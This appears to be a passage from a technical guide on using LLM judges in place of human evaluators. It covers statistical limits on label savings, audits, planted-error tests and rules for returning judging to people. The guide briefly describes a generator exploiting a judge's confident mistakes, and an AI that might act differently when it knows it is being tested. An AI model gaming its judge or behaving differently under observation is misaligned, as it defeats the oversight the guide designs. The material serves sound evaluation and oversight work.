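*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which is about 82% agreement in the balanced case. Below about 0.2, or 72% agreement, the AI labels aren't worth using. The guide also sets a minimum of 15 human labels and advises developers to adjust the judge on separate data. By this arithmetic, the AI judge that agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs would reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 31%.

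A related method, *Noisy but Valid* (2026), uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. It accounts for these error rates in a pass-or-fail test of the generator, which limits the risk of passing a bad one. Both methods correct an average but don't show which individual verdicts are wrong. Because a selection loop trains on individual verdicts, the methods are more useful for auditing than for labelling.

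### The limit when the judge is no better than the generator

Dorner and colleagues proved that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the generator it evaluates, using its verdicts can at most halve the number of reliable labels developers need, no matter how many verdicts they collect.

Developers want an unbiased estimate of b, the generator's share of right answers. The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the reliable labels are correct and cover a random sample, and that the judge's accuracy is at least one half but no higher than b. The researchers also prove that no unbiased method can beat the mixing formula under these conditions, so they only need to show that ρ² can't exceed one half.

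For example, suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in judging them. A judge could make that many by accepting every answer, which would make it useless. The most informative judge with this accuracy rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones, so even then a rejected answer has a 50% chance of being right.

For the general proof, let c be the chance that an answer is right once we know the judge's verdict. The remaining variance for that answer is c(1 − c). If U is the average of this over all answers, then

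ρ² = 1 − U / (b(1 − b))

Now guess at random whether each answer is right, saying "right" with probability c. The guess is wrong with probability 2c(1 − c), or 2U on average. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the generator, so does this guess, which means that 2U is at least 1 − b. Substituting this gives

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ 1/2

In the example, c is 1 for the 800 accepted answers and 0.5 for the 200 rejected ones, so U is 0.05 and ρ² is 0.44. The judge therefore saves at most 44% of the labels.

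The 64% saving in the table is consistent with the theorem because people approve only half of the answers there, so a judge with 90% agreement is much more accurate than the generator. The limit loosens when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator can save up to three quarters of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice. On MMLU, the number of labels fell by less than half unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge saved close to half the labels for some models, but never a full half. This fits the arithmetic, since GPT-4's reported 85% agreement with experts would save 49% in the balanced case.

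For a handover, the theorem matters mainly for how many reliable labels an audit needs. Measuring a success rate of about 90% to within three points takes about 384, and a judge that is itself 90% accurate can reduce this to 213 at best. The number is the same whether the AI judges ten thousand answers or ten million, so people can keep auditing long after the AI has taken over the rest of the judging. But Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they evaluate, so developers may eventually need experts to provide reliable labels.

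### Which comparisons to send to people

Human verdicts are most useful where the AI's are unreliable. Kim (2026) proposes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that an AI rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of evaluation where the AI predicts human ratings poorly. In standard sampling theory, the number of human checks for each kind should be proportional to its share of the work times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and people's. Suppose half of the comparisons are about facts, where the AI agrees with people 95% of the time, and half are about style, where it agrees 75% of the time. If the two possible verdicts are equally common, √(1 − ρ²) is 0.44 for facts and 0.87 for style, so developers with 300 human checks should use about 100 on facts and 200 on style.

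Another approach is to send only some comparisons to people. In 2024, Jung and colleagues proposed that AI judges abstain when they are not confident, and in 2025 Miranda and colleagues proposed learning from data which comparisons should go to people. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 comparisons. It is confident about 800 and gets 95% of those right, but it gets only 60% of the other 200 right, so it makes 120 mistakes in total. If people judge those 200 instead and get 85% right, the total falls to 70.

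The 40 confident mistakes remain. They may be the most harmful, because a generator trained on the AI's verdicts learns to produce answers that the AI confidently accepts. Developers therefore also need to have people judge a random sample of the confident cases. Dorner and colleagues also warn that abstaining can bias an evaluation if the judge abstains more often on some models' answers than on others'.

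### When the AI is right and people are wrong

An AI that judges better than people will lose points on any test that counts human verdicts as correct. To recognise such an AI, developers need evidence that doesn't come from the evaluators it would replace.

The best evidence is often a later outcome, such as whether the booking assistant's user has a ticket. Developers can record the human and AI verdicts before the outcome is known, then check which one it supports. This method has the same limits as delayed ratings.

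Experts with plenty of time can settle other cases, and they don't need to check everything. Suppose people and the AI disagree on 100 of 1,000 comparisons. On the other 900, both are right or both are wrong, so those comparisons can't affect which is more accurate. If the experts side with the AI on 60 of the 100, its accuracy is two percentage points higher than people's. If the AI and people were equally accurate, the experts would side with the AI on at least 60 only about 3% of the time. The experts shouldn't know which verdict came from the AI. They should also check some of the cases where people and the AI agreed, or they will miss the mistakes both made.

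Developers can plant errors in answers to test a judge without waiting for an outcome, because they already know which version is right. They take an answer that experts have checked, insert a subtle mistake, and have people and the AI choose between the two versions. If people choose the sound version 70% of the time and the AI does so 90% of the time, the AI is the better judge of that kind of mistake. If the AI chooses correctly in all of 300 such tests, developers can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of mistakes of that kind.

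The tests of CriticGPT showed, though, that planted errors differ from the ones models make naturally. Developers can reduce this difference by planting copies of real mistakes that experts found in the latest generator's answers. They should also mix the planted errors with ordinary work, so that neither people nor the AI can tell when they are being tested.

### A procedure by type of task

The table combines these methods, and the combination as a whole is a proposal. "Tried" means researchers have tested a step in some setting, and "proposed" means the step is only a suggestion here.

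| Task | Entry test | Continuing audit | People resume judging if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result, as with code | The judge matches the program on new problems (tried) | Run hidden tests on a random sample of approved answers (proposed) | Approved answers fail more often than at entry (proposed) |
| Experts can check the result, as with factual summaries | The judge beats ordinary evaluators on cases that experts have settled (proposed) and on planted errors (tried for code) | Experts check random verdicts and new planted errors in each round (proposed) | The judge's accuracy falls clearly below its entry level (proposed) |
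| Taste decides, as with tone | The judge passes an alternative annotator test, with human agreement of at least 0.2 (tried) | New evaluators compare the latest generator with an earlier one (tried with human judges) | The judge prefers the latest generator but people don't (proposed) |
| Groups disagree about the standard, as with political notes | The judge passes within every group (tried on one dataset) | Each group rates a fresh sample (proposed) | The judge fails for any group (proposed) |

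Where a program can check the result, developers should normally use the program as the judge and have the AI judge only what the program can't test. For other tasks, the audit has to use answers from the latest generator. Developers should repeat the entry test whenever they change the judge, its instructions or the range of topics.

Results for separate groups matter because an average can hide a minority's objections. Omar and colleagues tested AI judges on conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the ratings, but three of them failed among Latino raters. Even when a model passes, developers still have to decide whose objections should count. People should also review the standard from time to time, including some who rarely use the generator, since its regular users may have come to like its habits.

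Developers should set the rule for returning judging to people before the handover, while nobody depends on the AI yet. Suppose the AI judge was right on 90% of expert-checked comparisons when it took over, and experts check 200 random verdicts in each round. Developers could treat 30 or more mistakes as an alarm. A judge that was still 90% accurate would trigger the alarm in about 2% of rounds, while one whose accuracy had fallen to 80% would trigger it in about 97%. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 30%, so developers could first respond to an alarm by pausing training and checking several hundred more verdicts.

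If the larger check confirms the decline, people should resume labelling, and developers should go back to the last generator that passed its audit. To be ready for this, developers have to keep earlier versions of the generator and a group of evaluators who still judge regularly. Developers can also keep some reliable human verdicts in the training data throughout, since known answers to even 1% of problems largely prevented the collapse in the mathematics experiment.
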